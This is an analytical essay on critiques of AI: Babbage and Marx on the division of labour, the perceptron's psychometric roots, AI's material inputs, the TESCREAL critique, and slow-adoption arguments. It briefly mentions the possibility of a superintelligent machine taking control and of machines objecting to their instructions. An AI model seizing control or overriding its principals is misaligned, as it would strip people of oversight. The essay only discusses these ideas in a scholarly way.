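Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed the first mechanical computers, is a central figure in the book. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, Babbage (1832) calculated the cost of making a pound of pins. Ten people shared the work, which took seven to eight hours in all. The man who tinned the pins earned 72 pence a day, and the boy who twisted wire for the heads earned four and a half. The labour cost about 13 pence in total, but would have cost about 46 if the tinner had done every step himself at the same speed. Babbage concluded that an employer who divides up the work can buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. Economists now call this the Babbage principle.

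Dividing the work also prepares it for machinery. Once each step needs only a simple tool, someone can join the tools and drive them all from one source of power. Babbage thought this applied to mental work too. His example was from revolutionary France, where the government had asked the mathematician Gaspard de Prony for an enormous set of tables. Prony realised that he could not finish them in his lifetime, even with three or four good assistants. Then he read the chapter on pin-making in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

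Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators turned them into numbers and checked the results. Between sixty and eighty people did the remaining calculations by adding and subtracting. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who did.

Babbage used the square numbers to show how addition could replace multiplication. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 have gaps of 3, 5 and 7 between them, and each gap is 2 more than the last. Adding 2 to 7 gives the next gap, 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25. He pointed out that three clocks could do the same if each stroke of one moved the hand of the next. His Difference Engine was a much larger device of this kind, and he expected it to replace the whole of Prony's third group. The British government paid for the project until 1842. Tarnoff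 (2025) recounts in *The Labor Theory of AI* that Babbage completed only a small prototype because the full design proved too complicated to build.

Pasquinelli concludes that computing began as the automation of divided mental labour. This is plainly right for the Difference Engine, since Babbage said so himself. But Babbage also thought that, while workmen were best at devising tools and simplifying steps, combining the tools into a machine required "far other habits", including a wide knowledge of machinery and the ability to make mechanical drawings. So even in Pasquinelli's best case, the organisation of work supplied only part of the design.

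### Marx's reversal

Drawing on his close reading of Babbage, Karl Marx argued that changes in factory machinery led to better steam engines. Factories first acquired machines that could work many tools at once, and these needed more power than human muscles could supply. Marx rejected the common view that the steam engine caused the Industrial Revolution, because steam engines had existed since the late seventeenth century and had caused no revolution by 1780. Pasquinelli (2019), in *On the Origins of Marx's General Intellect*, takes this account as a model for the history of technology, arguing that the way a society organises work and wages shapes its machines, and not the other way round.

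*Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025), a lecture that sets out his current view, gives a later example. British cotton mills switched from water power to steam. Some historians think that steam was neither cheaper nor more productive, and that owners preferred it because they could build near towns and make their workers keep fixed hours. If so, employers' needs decided which machine spread but not what it could do, and steam engines had to work before anyone could prefer them.

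Marx also argued, in *Capital Volume One*, that the purpose of machinery under capitalism was to increase the unpaid labour employers get from workers, not to lighten the work. Suppose a worker needs six hours of a twelve-hour day to produce goods worth a day's wages, and works the other six unpaid. If machinery makes the things workers buy cheaper, their wages can fall in value, and four hours may be enough to cover them. The employer then gets eight unpaid hours instead of six.

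In the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that he wrote in 1857 and 1858, Marx used the English phrase "general intellect" for the knowledge that a whole society builds into its machines. He reasoned that if machines did most of the producing, labour time could no longer measure wealth, and capitalism would lose its foundation. Pasquinelli traces the phrase to the socialist William Thompson, who warned in 1824 that knowledge could be detached from workers and used against them. Marx's passage is a thin basis for a theory of AI. By the time of *Capital*, he had replaced the general intellect with the "collective worker", meaning everyone who cooperates in production, and had apparently given up the prediction. *Marx against Marx*, a critical study of the passage, argues that it is mainly about machinery as capital and is out of step with the rest of his thought.

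Marx limited his reversal. He wrote in the same notebooks that most machines had come from the analysis of workers' movements. But he allowed for another route once industry had matured and firms had put all the sciences to work: "invention then becomes a business". An AI company is such a business. Somebody could therefore accept everything Marx wrote about cotton mills and still think that scientists, not the division of labour, determine how neural networks work.

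### From IQ tests to the perceptron

Pasquinelli links Babbage to neural networks through the history of measurement. Employers who divide up work have to compare workers' skills, and in the twentieth century psychologists gave them a new way to do this with psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities, best known for the IQ test.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, the earliest direct ancestor of today's neural networks, in 1957. As Omodeo explains in *The Social Dialectics of AI*, the first version had a camera of 20 by 20 light sensors. These fed a layer of "associative" units, which fed a layer of "response" units that sorted each image into one of two classes. The machine learned by trial and error.

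According to Pasquinelli, Rosenblatt took the mathematics of his perceptron from psychometrics. A psychologist who gives someone 400 tests can treat the scores as a single point in a space of 400 dimensions. The perceptron's light sensors likewise turn an image into 400 numbers. The machine can then learn to recognise a shape by finding a boundary between the points that represent it and those that do not. On this reading, AI grew out of the tools that managers and officials used to rank people.

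Unlike a loom, which embodies one arrangement of work and can only weave, a machine-learning model can adapt to almost any pattern in its training data. The same sort of model can therefore guide a robot arm, translate a letter or describe a photograph. Pasquinelli (2023), in *The Automation of General Intelligence*, calls this "the automation of automation", because nobody has to break a task into steps before the machine can imitate it. He regards large models trained on a society's collected writing as the closest thing yet to Marx's general intellect. This supports the abstract view more than he seems to intend, because a machine that can take over any task for which it has examples is already fairly close to a general capacity.

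Even sympathetic reviewers of *The Eye of the Master* found its link between the perceptron and the division of labour weak. In New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines* (2024), Rob Lucas called the book probably the most sophisticated critical response to AI so far, but thought this link "less well-developed" than the rest. Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, was more critical, arguing that the chapters on Rosenblatt do not show concretely how relations between workers and employers drove the technology.

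Tarnoff offers a rival explanation based on military needs. The governments that paid for the first electronic computers wanted to break codes, aim artillery and design the hydrogen bomb, and the US Navy funded the perceptron hoping it would recognise enemy ships. Companies adapted these machines later, and controlling workers is only one of their uses. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, also acknowledged a debt to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that order emerges in a brain, as in a market, without anyone directing it. Hayek's influence is good evidence that social ideas entered the design of neural networks, but those ideas came from a theory of markets, not from the way factory work was organised.

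Pasquinelli answered Kohlbry in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies* (2024), restating the theory and warning against arguing from resemblance, which he thought acceptable for forming a hypothesis but not for defending a thesis. One of his examples was the historian Franz Borkenau, who had derived the mechanical world-picture of early modern science directly from the division of labour. Yet in the 2025 lecture Pasquinelli also argues from resemblance when he asserts a "structural isomorphism", or sameness of form, between labour, automation and commodities. To support this claim, he would need cases in which a change in the organisation of work led to a change in the design of neural networks.

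### Profit and model collapse

The lecture sorts theories of automation by what they treat as its cause: social conflict, the division of labour, the measurement of work or the pursuit of profit. Pasquinelli wants to combine them, and he does so with Marx's formula for the rate of profit:

$$p = \frac{s}{c + v}$$

Here c is a firm's spending on machinery and materials, v is its spending on wages, and s is the surplus, the value that workers add beyond their wages. Suppose a firm spends 50 on machinery and 50 on wages, and its workers add a surplus of 50. Its rate of profit is 50 per cent. If it automates until it spends 80 on machinery and 20 on wages, and each worker still adds as much as before, the surplus falls to 20 and the rate of profit falls to 20 per cent. The fall depends on Marx's assumption that only human labour creates new value, which most economists reject.

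Pasquinelli expects cycles rather than a steady decline. When workers resist, they push up wages, so firms automate. New kinds of job then appear and profits recover, until the technology has spread everywhere and the market stagnates. He takes this account from the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel, who thought downturns come from within the economy but recoveries need an outside shock, such as a war or the defeat of a labour movement.

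Pasquinelli also makes a more easily checked claim in the lecture, that language models are "increasingly struggling" to produce consistent output because they train on text that other models wrote. He sees this "model collapse" as a sign that the social order of AI has begun to decline. Experiments by Shumailov and colleagues do show such a collapse, but a modest share of human text prevented most of it. Models also did not get worse as ChatGPT filled the web with machine-written text. Developers trained the systems that proved open conjectures in 2026 long after this began. Pasquinelli may still be right that AI companies depend on a continuing supply of human work, but model collapse is poor evidence for it.

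### Mines, power stations and data workers

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) argues that AI depends on labour by looking at what the industry uses now, rather than at the history of the perceptron. It describes a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, and concludes that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent" because it consists of minerals, fuel, human labour and the institutions that organise them. But it does not follow that AI is not intelligent, since a brain also contains minerals and needs fuel.

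Crawford's account is hard to dispute as a list of inputs, though, and some of those inputs are very large. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and expected the figure to more than double by 2030. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on data centres for AI in one financial year. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

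Reliance on chips supports the dependence claim more strongly than reliance on electricity does. A share of 1.5 per cent leaves plenty of room for electricity use to grow worldwide, so power is mainly a local limit, because a company can order chips much faster than a region can build power stations and transmission lines. An earthquake or blockade affecting TSMC could interrupt the supply of chips everywhere, and nobody could replace its factories quickly.

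Data work is the input that fits Babbage best, because AI companies buy exactly the skill each step requires, as the pin manufacturer did. In 2009 researchers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for small payments, to label the pictures in ImageNet, the collection used to develop modern image recognition. A 2023 investigation by *Time* magazine found that workers in Kenya took home less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could teach its models to avoid it. Mercor, a firm that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade material for AI companies, reported in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average.

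The Kenyan wages are important evidence of who bears the burden of AI, but they are little guide to how fast it can grow, because work that firms can buy so cheaply is not scarce. The professional rates are more relevant to growth because they suggest that, as models improved, developers needed rarer skills to improve them further. If that continued, the supply of people who know more than the models would become a real constraint, though much less so in subjects where a program can check the answers.

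Investment can also dry up for reasons unrelated to AI research. Tarnoff describes how, in 2022, the US central bank raised interest rates and people spent less time and money online. The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell by 33 per cent, its worst year since 2008, and Meta lost close to two-thirds of its value. But OpenAI, which then had only a few hundred employees, released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, and in 2023 the index rose by 55 per cent. So a fall in share prices would slow the technology only if it lasted long enough for companies to cancel data centres. This is more likely now that progress costs so much more than it did in 2022.

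### Machines as workers

Pasquinelli thinks automation always depends on "living labour", the work of people as opposed to the past work stored in machines. Other Marxists disagree. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff criticise both colleagues who dismiss AI as hype and those who welcome it as a way out of capitalism. They think AI could become a general condition of production, something every firm relies on, like transport and electricity. They also take seriously the possibility of a machine with general intelligence.

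A machine with general intelligence would be a problem for Marx's theory of value. Marx said an architect differs from a bee in picturing a building before putting it up, and he thought machines could only pass on the value that people had already put into them. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors argue that a generally intelligent machine could do whatever makes human labour special. It might then create value as workers do, and capitalism could in principle continue without people.

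Mandel had reached the opposite conclusion. He held that full automation would destroy the surplus on which profit depends, and called this the "absolute inner limit" of capitalism. If he was right, full automation would ruin the economic system that produced it, but engineers might still be able to achieve it. Neither version of Marxism therefore implies that superintelligence is impossible, and *Inhuman Power* treats something close to it as a danger.

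### Whether origins set a limit

Prony's calculators are a good test of whether a technology that began by imitating labour has to stay within what the labourers could do. Babbage wanted a machine to replace the people who added and subtracted. Modern computers still use operations about as simple as theirs, but perform so many that they can do things no office of clerks ever did. Babbage expected the mathematicians in Prony's first group to keep their jobs, but the AI systems that proved open conjectures in 2026 were doing that group's work. AlphaGo Zero moved further from imitation when it surpassed human players without studying any of their games.

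So a machine's history does not limit what it can become, though its present inputs might. People who hold the abstract view have a reply for each input the materialists list. Automatic checks already replace many human raters, and models write training material for other models. Companies can build more power stations and chip factories, and robots might one day do much of the building. Lucas, who shares many of Pasquinelli's politics, concedes that pointing out the labour and resources behind AI "falls somewhat flat" when the machine can do what people ask of it.

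The reply is strong against the claim that some input will always require people, but weaker on timing. To automate a mine or a chip factory, companies need land, permits, money and machines supplied by existing mines and factories. Automating the researchers would not by itself produce more chips. How much this matters depends on how much more capability developers can get from the hardware they already have, which studies of labour cannot measure.

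Even if the reply is right, Lucas's main worry remains. He thinks the right response to these machines is "dread", because a few people at the top of an unstable world power control them. Automating the remaining inputs would make this worse, since owners would not have to bargain with workers they no longer needed. Tarnoff points to a difficulty for the owners too. Factory managers could control work because they had studied it and written down its steps, but nobody fully understands how a neural network works. An employer who replaces staff with such systems may gain obedient labour or may lose track of how the work gets done.

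### What to expect on the materialist view

If the materialists are right, progress in AI should follow money, energy and conflicts over labour more closely than new ideas. The leading systems should come from companies and countries that can finance large data centres and supply them with electricity. A long fall in investment, a shortage of power or an interruption in chip supplies should slow the whole field within a few years, even if researchers still have plenty of good ideas. Babbage's engine is an early example of this, although its design was already failing when the government withdrew its funding.

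Pasquinelli adds that employers automate soonest where wages are high and workers resist. This is harder to test with AI, because companies tend to want to automate expensive work whether or not anybody resists. A better test would compare similar jobs with similar pay in places where unions are strong and where they are weak.

The clearest evidence against the materialist view would be a long period in which capability kept rising quickly while spending on chips and electricity stayed flat. Better algorithms would then explain the progress that materialists attribute to capital. As long as spending and capability rise together, it is hard to tell which is causing the other.

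## Superintelligence as an idea with a history and interests

Companies have spent so much on AI partly because their investors believe it will lead to something like superintelligence. Critics who make genealogical claims ask where that belief came from and who gains from it. Some study the word "intelligence", and others study the people and companies that now use it.

### Intelligence as a way of ranking people

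Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, examines how people have used the concept of intelligence and leaves aside what intelligence is. Aristotle argued that men with more reason were born to rule and that anyone who lacked it was "a slave by nature". For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power by descent or divine right instead, and valued piety above cleverness. Cave thinks Aristotle's argument became attractive again in the seventeenth century, largely because colonial powers needed to justify taking other people's land.

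Attempts to measure intelligence came later. In 1869 the English scientist Francis Galton set out to show that mental ability was inherited and determined success in life. He coined the word "eugenics" and wanted to discourage people he thought inferior from having children. Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to find French children who needed special teaching. American psychologists in the eugenics movement then used such tests to rank everybody. They tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to rank races, with northern Europeans at the top. Brigham later admitted that the analysis was baseless, but by then it had helped bring about much stricter immigration laws.

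Cave suggests that this history still affects thinking about AI in several ways. One is that people exaggerate what intelligence does. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer "is a product of human intelligence". Many people in the eighteenth century would have credited hard work and thrift, and even Galton thought ability achieved little without zeal. Another effect is that fields that prize "brilliance", including computer science, employ fewer women and African Americans. Cave also thinks people worry too much about lawyers losing their jobs to AI and too little about the poor, whom automated systems are more likely to harm.

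Cave's most ambitious suggestion is that affluent white men have warned the loudest about superintelligence because they have the most to lose from a cleverer machine, since their privileges have long rested on a claim to superior intelligence. This may explain some of the fear, but it doesn't answer the argument for it. Aristotle said that the cleverer *should* rule, whereas Bostrom says only that a much cleverer machine might be *able* to take control and would have reasons to do so. Someone who rejects everything Aristotle said about slavery can still worry about that. Cave does not claim that the history refutes the science of intelligence, and does not want to abandon the word.

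### Choices inside the definitions

Philosophers call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes and evaluates. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that anyone who defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) therefore has to decide what is valuable, and often does so without admitting it.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", which leaves out raising one's own children. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. Some researchers exclude physical tasks, but Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine can make coffee in an unfamiliar American home. Most tests examine one system working alone. Legg and Hutter count only skill at reaching goals. A definition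 that also included judging whether a goal is worth having would encourage developers to build machines that can object to their instructions.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticise attempts to find a single general factor behind AI systems' scores on many tests, an approach psychologists have used with people. They are right that a correlation between scores does not prove that one underlying capacity exists, because the scores may rise and fall together for several different reasons. Test results alone are therefore not enough to confirm the abstract view.

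The argument about values has less effect on forecasts. "Healthy" is a thick concept too, but whether someone has pneumonia does not depend on anybody's values. Similarly, people can disagree about whether making coffee belongs in the definition of AGI and still test whether a machine can make it. Values do decide which machines are worth building, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the public to have a say in that through elected representatives or citizens' assemblies. They cite a study of forestry groups in India and Nepal that made it hard for women to take part, although women were the main users of the forests. The exclusion was unfair and made the groups less effective.

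### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticise the movement to build AGI. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. The first four are transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people; extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to new kinds of mind spreading through space; and singularitarianism, the expectation of superhuman machines. The other three are the rationalism of the LessWrong community; effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

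*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, explains how Gebru and Torres connect these ideologies to eugenics. Galton's followers tried to improve the population by influencing who had children. In the 1990s a second wave of enthusiasts hoped genetic engineering could improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism links the two, because twentieth-century eugenicists developed it. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Gebru and Torres add that the seven groups share members, rich donors, a preoccupation with IQ, and a belief that the future holds either paradise or extinction.

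The descent from Huxley is real but proves little. Galton also invented the statistical measure of correlation, and nobody thinks that medical researchers who use it are practising eugenics. Evidence about present attitudes matters more. Gebru and Torres quote offensive remarks by leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. If such attitudes are common, they are a good reason to worry about whom the industry's products will harm, but they don't affect whether anyone can build a superintelligence.

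Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that AGI is inherently unsafe. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job, they say, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that nobody knows how to build such a machine safely.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, accepts that the label identifies some real shared assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will help decide the future. American Republicans and Democrats likewise share a belief in elections, which a medieval peasant would notice. But people who share assumptions can want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would lead to the deaths of people whom AI could save. Many effective altruists worry about AI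 without accepting transhumanism.

Torres fears that people who value trillions of future lives will sacrifice those alive today. The evidence includes thought experiments, such as whether it is better to torture one person than to let an unimaginable number get dust in their eyes. Brennan replies that moral philosophers invent repugnant cases all the time and that Torres has found little sign of anyone acting on these. Brennan argues that the real dispute is factual, because anyone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change. That is mostly right, although a longtermist would act on a smaller probability than other people. But Brennan also says that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what a utopia should look like, which contradicts the claim that it is factual.

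Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, so on the most important practical question Yudkowsky is closer to Torres than to Andreessen. This makes it difficult to treat TESCREAL as one political programme. Gebru and Torres can answer that they never said everyone working on AGI held these beliefs, only that the beliefs drive the race. Farrell (2025) gives some support for this in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, saying that rationalists and longtermists founded OpenAI and persuaded rich people to fund it. But commercial rivalry could now keep the race going even if they all changed their minds.

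### Inevitability as a form of power

O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay focuses mainly on how company executives use these ideas. He also links RAND's Cold War strategists to early AI research. That link is sound for Newell and Simon, who developed their first reasoning program with a colleague at RAND, but doubtful for Alan Turing, who was already writing about intelligent machines in Britain in the 1940s.

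The history of the term "AGI" is better documented. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount that one researcher used it in 1997, and that Shane Legg suggested it in 2002 to two editors who needed a book title. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the term became mainstream only in 2018, when OpenAI included it in its stated mission. O'Sullivan objects that people now talk as if general AI were simply the next stage after AI, when it is a specific and disputed goal.

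O'Sullivan calls this process "the manufacture of inevitability". Executives say that AGI is coming whether anyone likes it or not, which draws attention away from their own decisions to build it. They usually predict it will arrive in five to twenty years, which is soon enough to justify enormous investment but far enough off that nobody has to answer for the forecast yet. Governments hesitate to regulate because they fear falling behind, and young researchers go where the money is. People pay less attention to present harms, such as software that times warehouse workers' movements.

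*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) looks for this rhetoric in two essays from 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both men say they are not prophets but make prophecies anyway. They present AGI as the next step in human history and admit risks while remaining optimistic. They also make their firms seem indispensable without mentioning the firms' commercial interests. Barkett argues that competitors have good reason to sound different, so the resemblance probably comes from the position their companies occupy. Two essays are weak evidence for this, though. The resemblance may also come from Amodei's time at OpenAI, where he worked until 2020, or from similar results in the two men's laboratories.

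O'Sullivan thinks the prophecy of superintelligence fulfils itself by attracting money. If so, the prediction is to that extent correct, which is hard to reconcile with his description of superintelligence as "speculative fiction". But belief and money are not always enough to make a prophecy come true. Farrell compares AI's prophets to the alchemists whom the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II paid to look for the philosopher's stone. They were confident and well funded, but they never found it.

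O'Sullivan's political point does not depend on any of this. Even if superintelligence is possible, people can still choose whether to build it and who should control it.

The claim that warnings about superintelligence serve the companies is weaker. O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of extinction look like responsible guardians and so escape regulation. Andreessen suspects some of the same executives of wanting regulation, because it would protect them from smaller competitors. Self-interest does not explain much if it can account for warnings whether they are meant to avoid regulation or to obtain it. Warnings have also led to proposals that companies opposed. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left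 Google the year before over fears about AI, supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, Anthropic gave an amended version lukewarm support, and the governor vetoed it.

### Disagreements about history

Fisher and Severini attribute the dispute much more to people's beliefs about history than to their interests. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to arrive and change society profoundly, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil are certain of this, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it probable. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth. Strong skeptics, including the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that such forecasts are worth making.

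Technical knowledge does not decide which camp someone joins. Fisher and Severini think it depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could anyone tell if it was?
2. How long a period should a forecast cover, and how much of the past should it draw on? Kurzweil starts with the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu refuses to look more than ten years ahead.
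3. Will innovations arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up? If they do, the result is something like a singularity. If they only keep pace, growth is steady, and if they fall behind, it stagnates.

The third question is hard to answer from past growth because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book, thinks Kurzweil mistook an S-curve for an exponential. But people who fit S-curves have to guess where growth will level off. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to stop at about 72 per cent of the population, and in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

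Fisher and Severini say that science cannot prove an answer to any of the three. They seem right about the second, which is a matter of judgement. The first matters less than they suppose, because a machine's proof of a theorem is valid whether or not the machine is "really" intelligent. On the third, they themselves cite a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Economists can repeat that estimate as machines take over research.

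Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in AGI reinforces itself. A company or government that thinks AGI is inevitable will want to build it first, and if enough of them think so, their competition may bring it about.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Dismissing a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In *The Archimedean Urge*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan observes that everyone's beliefs depend on accidents such as where they were born and went to school. If that were enough to discredit a belief, every belief would be discredited. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan (2019) also doubts that exposing an idea's origins undermines its justification as easily as critics hope.

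The origin of a belief does sometimes matter, however. Nobody should trust a thermometer whose needle is stuck at 20 degrees, even on days when the temperature happens to be 20. Philosophers call an argument "debunking" if it casts doubt on a belief because of how the belief was formed. As *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* explains, such an argument needs one premise about what caused the belief and another that this cause has no connection with the truth. The first premise is an ambitious empirical claim, and critics often support it with little more than a plausible story. The test is whether the process would have produced the belief even if the belief were false.

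Probability theory makes the test more exact. When someone asserts a claim, a listener should update as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{asserted})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{asserted})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{asserted} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{asserted} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4, and a company announces that it is coming. If the company would say so with 90 per cent probability when it was true and 80 per cent when it was false, the announcement should multiply the listener's odds by 90/80, or 1.125, which raises the estimate only to about 22 per cent. If an independent expert would say so with 90 per cent probability when it was true and 10 per cent when it was false, the expert's statement should multiply the original odds by 9,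 which raises the estimate to about 69 per cent.

When the fraction is 1, the assertion is no evidence either way, and the listener should stay at 20 per cent. So bad origins usually remove a reason to believe a claim without giving a reason to think it false. They count against the claim only if the fraction is below 1, as it might be for a firm that promises breakthroughs mainly when it has none to show.

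Good reasons can also be part of a belief's history. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* points out that a purely causal explanation of competent mathematical beliefs would be incomplete and misleading because it would leave out the reasons for them.

### Companies, rationalists and critics

Company forecasts are weak evidence of when superintelligence will arrive, because a firm that needs to raise billions has a strong motive to sound confident whether it is five years away or fifty. But when a company publishes a proof that a computer can check, its motives are irrelevant, because anyone can run the checker. Spending is better evidence than forecasts, since a firm that is wrong loses money, but it is weaker evidence if the firm is spending mainly out of fear that its rivals will.

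Some insiders have given up money to speak freely. When the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his views were correct.

Most rationalists have no stake in the AI companies, and Yudkowsky's ideas are older than any of the leading companies. Farrell, who disagrees with the rationalists, thinks the great majority are not unusually hypocritical. Something other than self-interest could have misled them. Farrell describes a "monocultural community" that developed its ideas from philosophy and science fiction long before anyone built the models. If a thousand people take a belief from the same few writers, their agreement adds little to the writers' own arguments.

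Surveys can hide this problem. Bostrom's 2014 book relied on polls of experts, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31 per cent of those asked replied, and that about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the polls' creators. People who attend AGI conferences tend to think that AGI is coming, so the polls might have given much the same answer whether or not it is. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged this difficulty. In the rationalists' favour, Yudkowsky began as an optimist about controlling AI and became a pessimist, so the community's opinions are not fixed. The rationalists also published their predictions early enough for others to check them against later events.

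The critics have interests and habits too. Fisher and Severini, both political scientists, conclude that the debate needs far more philosophers and political theorists, though they also blame academics for ignoring the subject. Scholars trained to look for power behind ideas will find it whether the ideas are true or false. O'Sullivan says his proposals do not depend on whether AGI arrives, and he could have written much the same essay if AGI were certain to arrive next year. Readers can therefore learn a lot from his essay about who benefits from the forecast, but almost nothing about whether it is correct.

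Critics could do more to show that the companies' forecasts come from interests rather than results. A historian with access to internal documents could compare the dates executives predicted in public with those their researchers predicted in private. If the public dates moved closer whenever a company needed money while the private ones stayed the same, that would be real evidence for the first premise of the debunking argument.

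## The case that capability becomes power only slowly

A company could be sincere in its forecasts and right about what its models will soon be able to do, but wrong about how soon they will change anything outside the laboratory. The fullest argument for expecting a long delay is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They also think superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is incoherent.

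Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains the essay's core claim that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when developers build it. Much of what limits its use lies outside the technology, so better AI does not remove those limits. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, interest in the essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they found this strange, because a weak model is no evidence for their view and a breakthrough would be no evidence against it.

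### From the laboratory to the workplace

In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Applications | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much it helps users | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
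| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for crowding includes the decades that neural networks spent out of fashion before they took over the field. They also cite a study of more than a billion citations, by Johan Chu and James Evans, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in subjects that publish more papers. Crowding looks like the weakest of the limits, because one network design, the transformer, has dominated AI for most of a decade and models have still improved enormously.

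The gap between methods and applications is easier to see. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. A product also has to work nearly every time. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never catches its own errors, will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time.

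Safety concerns slow early adoption. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan, Kapoor and others listed about 50 kinds of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most of it used decades-old statistical techniques.

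Slow adoption then slows the technology itself. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only hours of play against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which a better car could drive in more places and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Cotra and Narayanan discuss two separate delays in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers have to wait for the data to come in, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system makes its mistakes.

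Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often needs many parties to act together. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object to measuring a model's spread by how many people have access to it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day.

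### Shafts, belts and motors

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand within reach of the shaft, and the whole shaft turned even when only a few machines were in use.

Electric power went on sale in 1882. Inc42's *AI And Electricity* points out that early designs for electrically driven machinery kept the centralised layout of the steam-powered factory, so an owner might replace the engine with one large motor and leave the shafts and belts alone. Later, owners gave each group of machines a motor, and eventually they gave one to every machine, which finally let them arrange the floor in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930. Electric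 drive used less energy, but Devine thinks it mattered more that factories got more output from the same labour and capital.

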